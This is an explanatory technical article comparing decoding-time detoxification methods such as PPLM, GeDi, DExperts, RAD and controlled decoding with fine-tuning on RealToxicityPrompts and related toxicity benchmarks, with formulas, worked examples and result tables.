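# Comparing decoding-time detoxification with controlled decoding, self-detoxification and fine-tuning on toxicity benchmarks

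## How a toxicity comparison is set up

Detoxifying a language model means getting it to write fewer insults, slurs, threats and other abusive remarks. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, some of it abusive, and they can reproduce the abuse even when given a harmless sentence to continue. To reduce this, researchers generally either train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is writing. Since 2020 they have compared the results mostly on one set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and with one automatic scorer, Google's Perspective API. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

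### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token v with logit z_v,

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

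If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Most papers adjust the probabilities before sampling, for reasons unrelated to toxicity. One such adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a fixed number. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 87%. At 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%, so repeated runs from the same prompt produce almost the same text.

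Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the example keeps the first two tokens, which total 91%, drops the third, and rescales the remaining probabilities to 73% and 27%. Both techniques are used because sampling unlikely tokens tends to make generated text incoherent. If the third token were a slur, nucleus sampling would remove it without any detoxification method. A comparison that samples more narrowly for one method than for another will therefore attribute the effect of sampling to the method.

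### The methods under comparison

Controlled decoding methods raise or lower next-token probabilities according to a score for the desired property, here the absence of toxicity. The score usually comes from a second model, which might be a toxicity classifier or a small language model trained on abusive comments. With the small language model, the method lowers the probability of tokens that model rates as likely. A setting for steering strength, often written β, controls how much the probabilities change.

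Self-detoxification works without a second model. Such a method might describe toxic text in the prompt, find which tokens become more likely, and lower their probabilities. Or it might look for signs of toxicity in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes before the logits. Most of these methods also leave the weights unchanged, so they too count as decoding-time methods.

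Fine-tuning trains the model further, either on text selected to be harmless or with a reward for harmless output. The fine-tuned model then needs no intervention during decoding.

The categories are less distinct than their names suggest, because a method described as working "without a second model" may still need a trained component. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) sort thirteen earlier methods by what each one needs: retraining, gradients during generation, a learned extra component, or a handwritten prompt. They list SASA, which steers by the model's own internal representations, as needing a learned component because it must first learn which regions of those representations correspond to toxic text. They don't list PPLM, an early method that steers with a trained toxicity classifier, as needing one, which looks like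 a mistake.

Two cruder methods are useful baselines. The simpler one uses a list of banned words and sets a token's probability to zero whenever that token would complete a word on the list. The other, resampling, generates a continuation, checks it with a filter, and discards it and tries again if it fails. If the filter rejects a share q of all drafts, each accepted text takes 1/(1 − q) drafts on average, so a filter that rejects one draft in ten requires about 11% more generation, and one that rejects half requires twice as much. A steering method that is slower than resampling and no better is hard to justify. If the same scorer filters the drafts and later grades the results, however, the accepted text is guaranteed to pass, so the grade is not independent evidence.

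### The prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues built RTP in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) to imitate autocomplete, where a person types half a sentence and the model finishes it. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and scored their toxicity with Perspective. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split each one in half, using the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt.

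Sampling by score makes the set much nastier than the web. Half of the sentences score 0.5 or more by design, while only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents do. Cutting the sentences undid part of this, because the offensive material usually sits in one half only, and in the end 21,744 prompts counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. (The released file is slightly larger, at 99,442 prompts, according to TensorFlow's *real toxicity prompts*.)

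Later papers often use only a subset of the prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) created the non-toxic subset for *DExperts* by randomly selecting 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts. They had in mind a user who receives abuse without provoking it. The challenging subset comes from Gehman and colleagues, who identified the prompts that led every unmodified model they tested to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9. The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of the CTRL model. They counted 1,225 such prompts, while the subset Saglam and Kalogerias use has 1,199. Many of these prompts are already toxic. Those that look innocent tend to end just after an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a stock phrase such as "full of".

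Recent work uses two other prompt sets alongside RTP, though both were made for other purposes. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contains 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, covering 43 groups in five domains (profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology). It was designed to measure social bias by testing whether models write about some groups differently from others.

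AttaQ is a set of 1,402 hostile questions from IBM, aimed at models that follow instructions. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, gathered the questions in three ways. They took opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to make an AI assistant misbehave, and kept those that had worked. They also had a language model write questions on a list of worrying topics. Finally, they took 94 offences from Wikipedia's page on crime and had a model break each into concrete actions, then write questions a would-be offender might ask.

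A model can answer an AttaQ question politely and still explain how to hide a crime. Kour and colleagues scored models' responses both for harmfulness and for hate, abuse and profanity, and found a correlation of only −0.1 between the two scores. A low toxicity score on AttaQ therefore mostly shows that the answer was polite. Saglam and Kalogerias add that unmodified models already score low on BOLD and AttaQ, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. In practice, comparisons rely mostly on RTP, where the challenging subset leaves the most room for improvement.

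### What the scorer measures

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, defines toxicity in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as threats, insults and profanity, but later work usually uses only the general toxicity score.

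That score runs from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes it as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily nastier. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to the people who rated the training data required only one of these two conditions.

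Researchers disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it as one because Jigsaw calibrates the scores to match how often raters found comments toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did this on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real source of text. On such a collection, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a comment is toxic are nine to one. If the same scorer is used on a forum where one comment in fifty is toxic, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as before, the odds fall to 9 × 1/49, or a probability of about 16%. This matters less when comparing two methods on the same prompts with the same scorer than when reading a toxic rate as the share of text that people would find offensive.

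The scorer also makes mistakes, more of them for some groups of speakers than for others. Jigsaw has retrained it without notice and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will keep it running only until 31 December 2026.

### From scores to a results table

The model usually writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores all of them. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Gehman and colleagues named it expected maximum toxicity, and the dataset's project page, the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, describes it as measuring the "worst-case scenario". The toxic rate, which some papers call toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

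Both numbers rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. Suppose each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic. With 25 continuations, the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. With three, as in Saglam and Kalogerias's experiments, the same model would have a toxic rate of about 3%.

Low toxicity alone is cheap to achieve, since a model that only ever wrote "and and and" would offend nobody. Papers therefore report perplexity as well, usually as a stand-in for fluency. A reference model, ideally a larger one, works through the generated text and assigns each token a probability given what came before. Perplexity is

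exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_i)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(x_i) is the probability that the reference model gave to token i. A value of 20 means that the reference model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers read lower values as more fluent, although repetitive text is easy to predict too.

Counting distinct n-grams partly guards against that. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams by the length of the text. "The dog and the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its score for single words (Dist-1) is 0.8. Liu and colleagues report Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 over the 25 continuations of each prompt.

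### The 2020 comparison

The RTP paper also contained the first comparison of detoxification methods on its prompts. Gehman and colleagues took the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and changed it in five ways. In two of these they trained it further:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) means three more passes of ordinary training, here over about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText.
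- Attribute conditioning puts a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker in front of each training document. At generation time the non-toxic marker goes in front of the prompt.

The other three changed only the decoding:

- Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token goes with toxic or non-toxic text, multiplies that by a strength β (set to 3) and adds the result to the token's logit.
- The word filter bans a public list of profanities and slurs.
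- PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Models, has a toxicity classifier inspect the model's internal representations at each step and uses the classifier's gradients to nudge them in a less toxic direction.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
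| DAPT | 0.57 | 0.37 | 59% | 23% |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.73 | 0.49 | 84% | 44% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 80% | 39% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 43% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 49% | 17% |

With banned words, 43% of harmless prompts still produced something toxic within 25 tries, compared with 48% for the unmodified model. DAPT, which only trains the model further on clean text, lowered the rate to 23%. That is close to the worked example above and would correspond to about a 1% chance per continuation if every prompt carried the same risk, compared with 2.6% for the unmodified model. Some prompts are surely riskier than others, in which case the true averages are higher. Gehman and colleagues concluded that no method they tested was failsafe.

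PPLM has the best numbers in the table, but they are not comparable with the rest. It needed 14 seconds per continuation where plain GPT-2 needed 0.2, so the researchers ran it on 10,000 prompts instead of the full set and drew 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. They also ran it on the medium-sized GPT-2 with top-k sampling at k = 10, while everything else used nucleus sampling. The model size probably matters little, since the small and medium versions had almost the same toxicity in a separate check, but the number of continuations matters a lot. A toxic rate of 17% over 10 continuations would become 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 37%, over 25 if all prompts were equally risky, and would stay near 17% if a few prompts produced all the toxic continuations. On toxic prompts, the same calculation gives a range of 49% to 81%. DAPT's rates, 23% overall and 59% on toxic prompts, fall inside these ranges,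 so the table doesn't show which of the two methods did better.

PPLM had the lowest toxicity of the methods compared in 2020. A year later Liu and colleagues ran it again on GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations per prompt and the same nucleus sampling as the other methods. On harmless prompts it had almost no effect, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.520, against 0.527 for the unmodified model and 0.428 for DAPT. The number of continuations and the sampling may not explain the whole difference from the 2020 result, because Liu and colleagues could run PPLM on only 1,000 prompts and had to retrain its classifier to fit the larger model.

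The 2020 fluency check also differed from later ones. Gehman and colleagues measured how well the models predicted held-out web text and found that perplexity barely changed, from 18.04 for GPT-2 to 18.57 after DAPT and 19.00 with vocabulary shifting. They concluded that the methods had not damaged the model. But a model can predict human-written text well and still generate awkward sentences. They also reported no perplexity for PPLM or the word filter.

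Liu and colleagues kept much of the design anyway, including the 25 continuations, the 20-token limit, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, both toxicity measures and the DAPT recipe. They switched to the non-toxic subset, used the larger GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the generated text, added distinct n-gram scores and asked human raters to compare a sample of outputs. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) still follow that version closely, but they draw three continuations at temperature 0.1 and rerun every baseline.

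Results in this format have led to several views that cannot all be right. One is that steering with an external model during generation works as well as retraining, and avoids having to train a large model again. Another is that the external model is unnecessary, because a model that has learned to produce abuse must also represent internally what abuse looks like. Gehman and colleagues took DAPT's results as a reminder of how much the training data matters, which favours changing the weights. The most sceptical view is that the shared benchmark cannot rank these methods at all, and PPLM's drop from first place to last within a year is a fair argument for it.

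## The case for steering with an external model during generation

Researchers who favour steering with an external model point out that retraining a large model is expensive, has to be repeated for every new model, and is often impossible for people who can reach a model only through a company's interface. Deng and Raffel (2023) add in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that extra training can make a model worse at kinds of text the new training data didn't cover. They instead train a small scorer once and use its scores to adjust the large model's choice of each token, leaving the large model's weights unchanged. The same scorer could then steer many large models.

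The operator can also choose the steering strength at run time. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, describe their controllers as a set of "control knobs". Setting the strength to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas a retrained model keeps the changes made in training. A company could run one copy of a model with strong steering for a children's homework site and weak steering for moderators who need to discuss abuse.

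Liu and colleagues go further and argue that training approaches can steer a model towards good text but not away from bad text. This is wrong as a general claim, because reinforcement learning can penalise toxic output. It does hold for DAPT, the fine-tuning baseline in their experiment, which learns only from clean web pages.

### Changing the odds of the next token

Most of these methods rest on Bayes' rule. Let P(x) be the probability that the base model writes text x, and P(a | x) the probability that text x has the wanted attribute a, such as being harmless. Then

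P(x | a) ∝ P(x) · P(a | x),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The base model already supplies P(x). Only P(a | x) needs training, and a much smaller model can learn it.

In practice the software multiplies each candidate token's probability by some factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) the factor is e^(βρ), where ρ is a reward between 0 and 1 and β is the steering strength. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is such a", the base model has three candidates, and β is 5:

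| Candidate | Probability before | Reward ρ | Factor e^(5ρ) | Probability × factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jerk | 0.60 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| gentleman | 0.30 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 27.0 | 0.79 |
| character | 0.10 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 5.5 | 0.16 |

At β = 1 the probabilities would be 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13, and at β = 50 "gentleman" would get more than 0.99. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding 0.1 to all three multiplies every factor by the same number, which the rescaling cancels. So if every candidate is equally offensive, the steering does nothing at that step, however low the rewards are.

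### PPLM

PPLM is older than GeDi, DExperts and RAD. Other researchers had already tried reweighting next-token probabilities, but PPLM changes the model's internal representations instead. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, stores a set of numbers for every token it has read and uses them to compute the next logits. PPLM edits those stored numbers at each step:

1. The model runs as usual, and a small classifier estimates from its hidden states how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute.
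2. The software computes the gradient, which is the direction of change that would raise this estimate fastest, and moves the stored numbers a little way along it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The model runs again with the edited numbers, and the software samples a token from the new probabilities.

The classifier has about a thousand weights per attribute, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model it steered. Dathathri and colleagues found that steering with the classifier alone soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores as having the desired attribute. To prevent this, they added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and blended the edited probabilities with the original ones before sampling.

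Their detoxification test was small and gave mixed results. With trigger strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary one-word prompts, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". If the method helps a lot against adversarial triggers but only a little otherwise, that would fit Liu and colleagues' later finding of almost no effect on harmless prompts.

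Another of their experiments bears on whether steering is better than simply resampling. They asked people whether generated text had the intended positive or negative sentiment:

| Procedure | Samples with the intended sentiment |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2, one sample | 19.3% |
| Several samples, keeping the one the classifier scored highest | 41.5% |
| PPLM steering, one sample | 39.6% |
| PPLM steering and several samples | 73.7% |

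For sentiment, steering alone did no better than resampling, and it lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. For topics such as religion or computers, resampling raised the success rate only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while steering raised it to 46.9%. Dathathri and colleagues explain that a random sample is fairly likely to have a given sentiment, so a few tries will find one. Harmless continuations are even more common, so resampling should be a strong competitor to steering in detoxification, at least on harmless prompts.

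### GeDi

PPLM has to run calculations backwards through the large model several times for every token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a small language model as the classifier, which can assess every candidate for the next token in only two runs. Appending each candidate to the text and classifying the result separately would take over 20,000 classifications per step with a vocabulary of over 20,000 tokens.

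Krause and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on comments with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label in front. Given either label, the trained model produces a probability for every possible next token. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)].

Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well, and a candidate token has a probability of 2% under the non-toxic label and 8% under the toxic one. Its class probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. A token with 5% under both labels gets 0.5. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this class probability raised to a power ω, which sets the steering strength. It then drops tokens with low class probabilities, but keeps enough tokens to choose from.

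Comparing the two labels also cancels out whatever they have in common, such as the style of the training text. Krause and colleagues showed this with a model trained on film reviews. When they used the model to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone, raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2 XL.

To test detoxification, people rated 100 samples per model. With GeDi, toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there were few samples and the prompts came from one set of toxic comments. GeDi was also more than 30 times faster than PPLM. However, it requires the guide and the base model to split text into the same tokens, since it combines their probabilities token by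 token.

### DExperts

Liu and colleagues kept the idea of contrasting two small language models but dropped the class probability. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on harmless comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). If the base model's logits are z, the expert's z⁺ and the anti-expert's z⁻, the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

DExperts multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α before rescaling, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the token's probabilities under the expert and anti-expert. If these are 2% and 8%, the ratio is one quarter. At α = 2, the setting in the main DExperts experiment, this divides the token's original probability by 16. GeDi averages its evidence over the length of the text, so a single bad word counts for less as the text grows. DExperts avoids this because it compares only the next token's probabilities.

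Before steering, DExperts restricts the candidates to the base model's nucleus (p = 0.9) by setting every other logit to minus infinity. It then adds the correction and samples from the remaining tokens. The expert and anti-expert therefore can't restore a token to which the base model assigned low probability. In the earlier example, this step would keep "jerk" and "gentleman" and remove "character". If every token in the nucleus is offensive, however, DExperts can't avoid choosing an offensive one.

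Liu and colleagues took their training data from a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic and 1.4 million that no rater had. Because both models learned from online comments, subtracting one from the other removes most of what is specific to such comments and leaves the difference in toxicity.

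### The DExperts experiment

The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of the 10,000 prompts in the non-toxic subset, but ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts. "Small", "medium" and "large" refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
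| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |

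These are strong results for steering. DExperts had about a third of DAPT's toxicity rate at roughly the same perplexity. Small experts reduced toxicity as much as large ones did, but the generated text was somewhat less fluent.

Most of the effect seems to come from the anti-expert. Generating text directly with the expert, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on harmless comments, barely reduced toxicity. Using the anti-expert with the base model in place of the expert lowered the toxic rate to 19.1%, but made the text less fluent and more repetitive.

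DExperts used 160,000 examples of toxic comments to avoid and DAPT used none, so the gap between their results reflects this extra information as well as steering. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned to avoid the same comments, which the experiment didn't include.

Liu and colleagues also had people compare DExperts with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 of the prompts, using two continuations from each model. For each of the 960 pairs, three raters chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more relevant, with ties allowed. DExperts won on toxicity against all four models, and raters found it as fluent as unmodified GPT-2. Its toxicity margin over GPT-2 was modest, though, with raters picking DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2.

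The modest margin makes sense because the toxic rate is based on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw randomly chosen ones. If every continuation carried the same risk, toxic rates of 52% and 12.8% would correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% per continuation, so most pairs would contain nothing toxic. The benchmark figure makes the improvement look bigger than a user would notice in a single reply, but the improvement would still matter to a service that produces millions of replies.

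Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, a model they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they applied the correction to those. The toxic rate fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about as low as for GPT-2. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used PPLM on Ada, because that method requires editing the model's hidden states.

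The other test varied the amount of training data. With 40,960 tokens, or about 650 toxic comments, and an equally small set for the expert, DExperts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Fine-tuning took around three minutes on one GPU. More data improved the results further. This is perhaps the most useful finding in the paper, because a forum with its own definition of unacceptable language could plausibly collect 650 examples.

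### Reward-Augmented Decoding

RAD replaces the pair of language models with a single model that outputs a reward. At each step it takes the k likeliest tokens, appends each to the text so far, obtains a reward ρ for each resulting string, and samples from

softmax(z + βρ).

Deng and Raffel built the reward model from GPT-2 Small and trained it on 2 million comments with toxicity labels between 0 and 1. The model has to score unfinished text, so they trained it to predict the whole comment's label from every prefix of that comment. They weighted each error in proportion to the prefix's length.

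The reward model reads text in one direction, so its representation of each token doesn't depend on later tokens. When a token is added at the end, the software can reuse its stored calculations for the earlier text. A model that reads in both directions would have to process the whole text again for every candidate token. With k candidates at each of m steps, the work grows with k × m for the one-directional model and k × m² for the two-directional one.

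On GPT-2 Large with k = 20, the run-time knob behaved as promised:

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.2% | 15.93 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 |

The unmodified model had an average maximum toxicity of 0.384 and a toxic rate of 25.7%. Both figures are lower than those from 2021 because Perspective had changed. DExperts scored 0.201 and 2.1% when Deng and Raffel rescored its saved outputs with the newer version. They also say that RAD matches methods that retrain the model, but this claim depends on numbers taken from another paper.

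RAD's toxicity scores are clearly lower than DExperts' at β = 50 and above. The perplexities are harder to compare, because RAD sampled from the top 20 tokens and DExperts used nucleus sampling. Letting RAD choose among 50 tokens instead of 20 raises its perplexity from 13.70 to 18.97 at β = 100.

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) provide a fairer test in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They ran DExperts and their own variant of RAD on the same 1,000 prompts, both with top-20 sampling, and varied the strength of each method. The RAD variant had the better trade-off curve, which they attribute to training its scorer to predict toxicity directly, whereas DExperts trains language models to imitate comments.

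Their variant, RAD-Q, removes RAD's main inefficiency. RAD needs a separate reward calculation for each of the k candidates, while RAD-Q reads the text once and scores the whole vocabulary. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers h and each token v as a list e(v), and computes

reward = h·w + h·W e(v),

where w and W hold learned weights. The term h·w rates the text so far, and h·W e(v) adjusts that rating for the candidate. When Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q to imitate RAD, it came close to the original. At β = 200 its average maximum toxicity was 0.117 against RAD's 0.115, with perplexities of 15.8 and 15.0.

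The shortcut restricts what the scorer can represent. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a long list of names in which each combination of first name and surname is either allowed or blocked. RAD can learn such a list, but RAD-Q can't fit it exactly once the list is larger than the model's internal dimension. The toxicity data didn't require modeling anything this complex, though the researchers caution that some kinds of toxicity might.

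### Controlled Decoding

All these methods have to score unfinished sentences, and it isn't obvious what the score should measure. "He grabbed her by the" contains no offensive word, but many of its likely endings are unpleasant. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define the score as a value, the average reward the finished text would receive if the base model wrote the rest.

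They then ask which next-token probabilities would be best. Let p be the base model's distribution and π the steered one. For each token they maximise

λ × (expected gain in value) − KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) = Σ π(v) log[π(v)/p(v)].

The KL term is the price of departing from the base model, and λ sets how much departure a given gain is worth. The solution is unique:

π(v) ∝ p(v) · e^(λV),

where V is the value of the text with token v added. This is RAD's formula with a value in place of the reward, so the earlier example can serve as a check. Suppose its rewards are correct values and λ is 5. The unmodified probabilities give an average value of 0.47. The reweighted ones give 0.85, which is worth 5 × 0.38 = 1.90, and their KL divergence is 0.72, leaving 1.18. Always choosing "gentleman" gives the highest possible value, 0.90, but its KL divergence is 1.20 and it leaves only 0.95.

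The proof shows how to use a correct value, but that value still has to be learned. RAD learned from human-written comments, so its reward reflects how a commenter would finish the sentence, which may differ from how the base model would. Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE, named after an earlier method, has the base model write complete responses and labels every prefix of a response with its final reward. CD-Q can use existing text. It trains the value of an unfinished text to equal the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text.

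The scorer can reweight single tokens, as in RAD, or choose between blocks of tokens. In the blockwise version, the base model drafts K continuations of M tokens each, the scorer picks the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. This resembles best-of-K, which picks the best of K complete responses.

Mudgal and colleagues compared these procedures with PPO, DPO and IPO, which change the model's weights. PPO uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for good responses, DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and IPO is a variant of DPO with an added safeguard against overfitting. The base model was the smallest in Google's PaLM 2 family. They plotted each method's improvement against the KL divergence from the base model, so that a method wouldn't look better just because it changed the model more.

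- **Longer replies.** Reweighting single tokens gave a better trade-off than PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, and with K = 6 it matched best-of-K with K = 50.
- **Helpful and harmless replies.** Reweighting single tokens gave little improvement over the baselines. Blockwise CD-Q clearly beat PPO and IPO but fell short of best-of-K.
- **Summaries of Reddit posts.** Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, and best-of-K again did better than both.

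A larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies and summaries. None of the experiments used a toxicity benchmark, so they support the case for steering only indirectly. Adjusting single tokens, as GeDi, DExperts and RAD do, worked least well on the task closest to detoxification, helpful and harmless replies, where it barely worked at all. The scorer's inaccuracy may be the reason. It picked the reply that people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from and 50% for guessing.

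The experiments support the claim that steering is flexible. Improving helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer, and Mudgal and colleagues counteracted this by adding a length scorer at run time, though quality fell somewhat. PPO or DPO would have needed a new training run for each such mix of objectives. Steering also combined well with retraining. On a model already trained with DPO, blockwise CD-Q needed only 8 drafts per block to roughly match the result it reached with 32 drafts without DPO.

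### Reusing one scorer across models

The claim that one small scorer can steer many large models has had several tests. Mudgal and colleagues moved their scorer to two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, one for reply length and one for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it performed about as well as best-of-K on both. Deng and Raffel tried something harder and used their GPT-2 Small reward model to steer LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with up to 65 billion weights. Troshin and colleagues later steered LLaMA-2 using RAD with a scorer built from TinyLLaMA, a small model with the same tokenizer. Average maximum toxicity in these experiments was as follows:

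| Base model | Scorer | Unsteered | β = 50 | β = 100 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Small | 0.384 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| LLaMA 7B | GPT-2 Small | 0.338 | 0.250 | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA 13B | GPT-2 Small | 0.336 | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.187 |
| LLaMA 33B | GPT-2 Small | 0.337 | 0.258 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| LLaMA 65B | GPT-2 Small | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.197 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | TinyLLaMA | – | 0.162 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
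| LLaMA-2 13B | TinyLLaMA | – | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.091 |

The GPT-2 scorer worked almost as well on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model as on one a ninth of its size, but much less well on either than on GPT-2. At β = 100, it cut average maximum toxicity by about a third for the LLaMA models and by 61% for GPT-2 Large. The LLaMA models' toxic rate was still 7% to 8%, compared with 0.5% for GPT-2. Raising β to 500 lowered their average maximum toxicity to about 0.13 but more than doubled perplexity.

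Deng and Raffel suspect that a difference in tokenizers is the cause. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large divide text into the same tokens, but LLaMA divides it differently. If LLaMA split "assistant" into two tokens, starting with "ass", while GPT-2 treated it as one, the scorer would have to rate a fragment that it would normally never receive in that position, and might score it as an insult. Deng and Raffel recommend using a small model from the base model's own family as the scorer.

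The TinyLLaMA results fit this explanation. With a matching tokenizer, the toxic rate at β = 100 was 0.4% for both LLaMA-2 models. A change in the Perspective API is unlikely to be the reason, because Troshin and colleagues also repeated RAD on GPT-2 Large and got 0.149, close to Deng and Raffel's 0.148. However, TinyLLaMA has 1.1 billion weights, about nine times as many as GPT-2 Small, and a larger scorer may score toxicity more accurately. Separating the two explanations would require testing a scorer of TinyLLaMA's size with a mismatched tokenizer.

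Size can matter even when the tokenizers match, as Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*. Their method, DetoxiGen, uses only a toxic counterpart of the base model and works with probabilities instead of logits:

P = P_base + α(P_base − P_toxic).

The software sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales. With α = 5, the value Niu and colleagues chose, fairly small differences between the models have large effects. Suppose the toxic model gives "jerk", "gentleman" and "character" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Jerk" comes out at −0.4, which is set to 0, and the other two end up with 91% and 9%.

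On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.254, with a perplexity of 27.5. DExperts had a higher average maximum toxicity, 0.314, but Niu and colleagues copied that figure from the 2021 paper. Unmodified GPT-2 Large had a toxic rate of 40% in their own validation run and 52% in the copied results, so part of DetoxiGen's advantage probably comes from the scorer.

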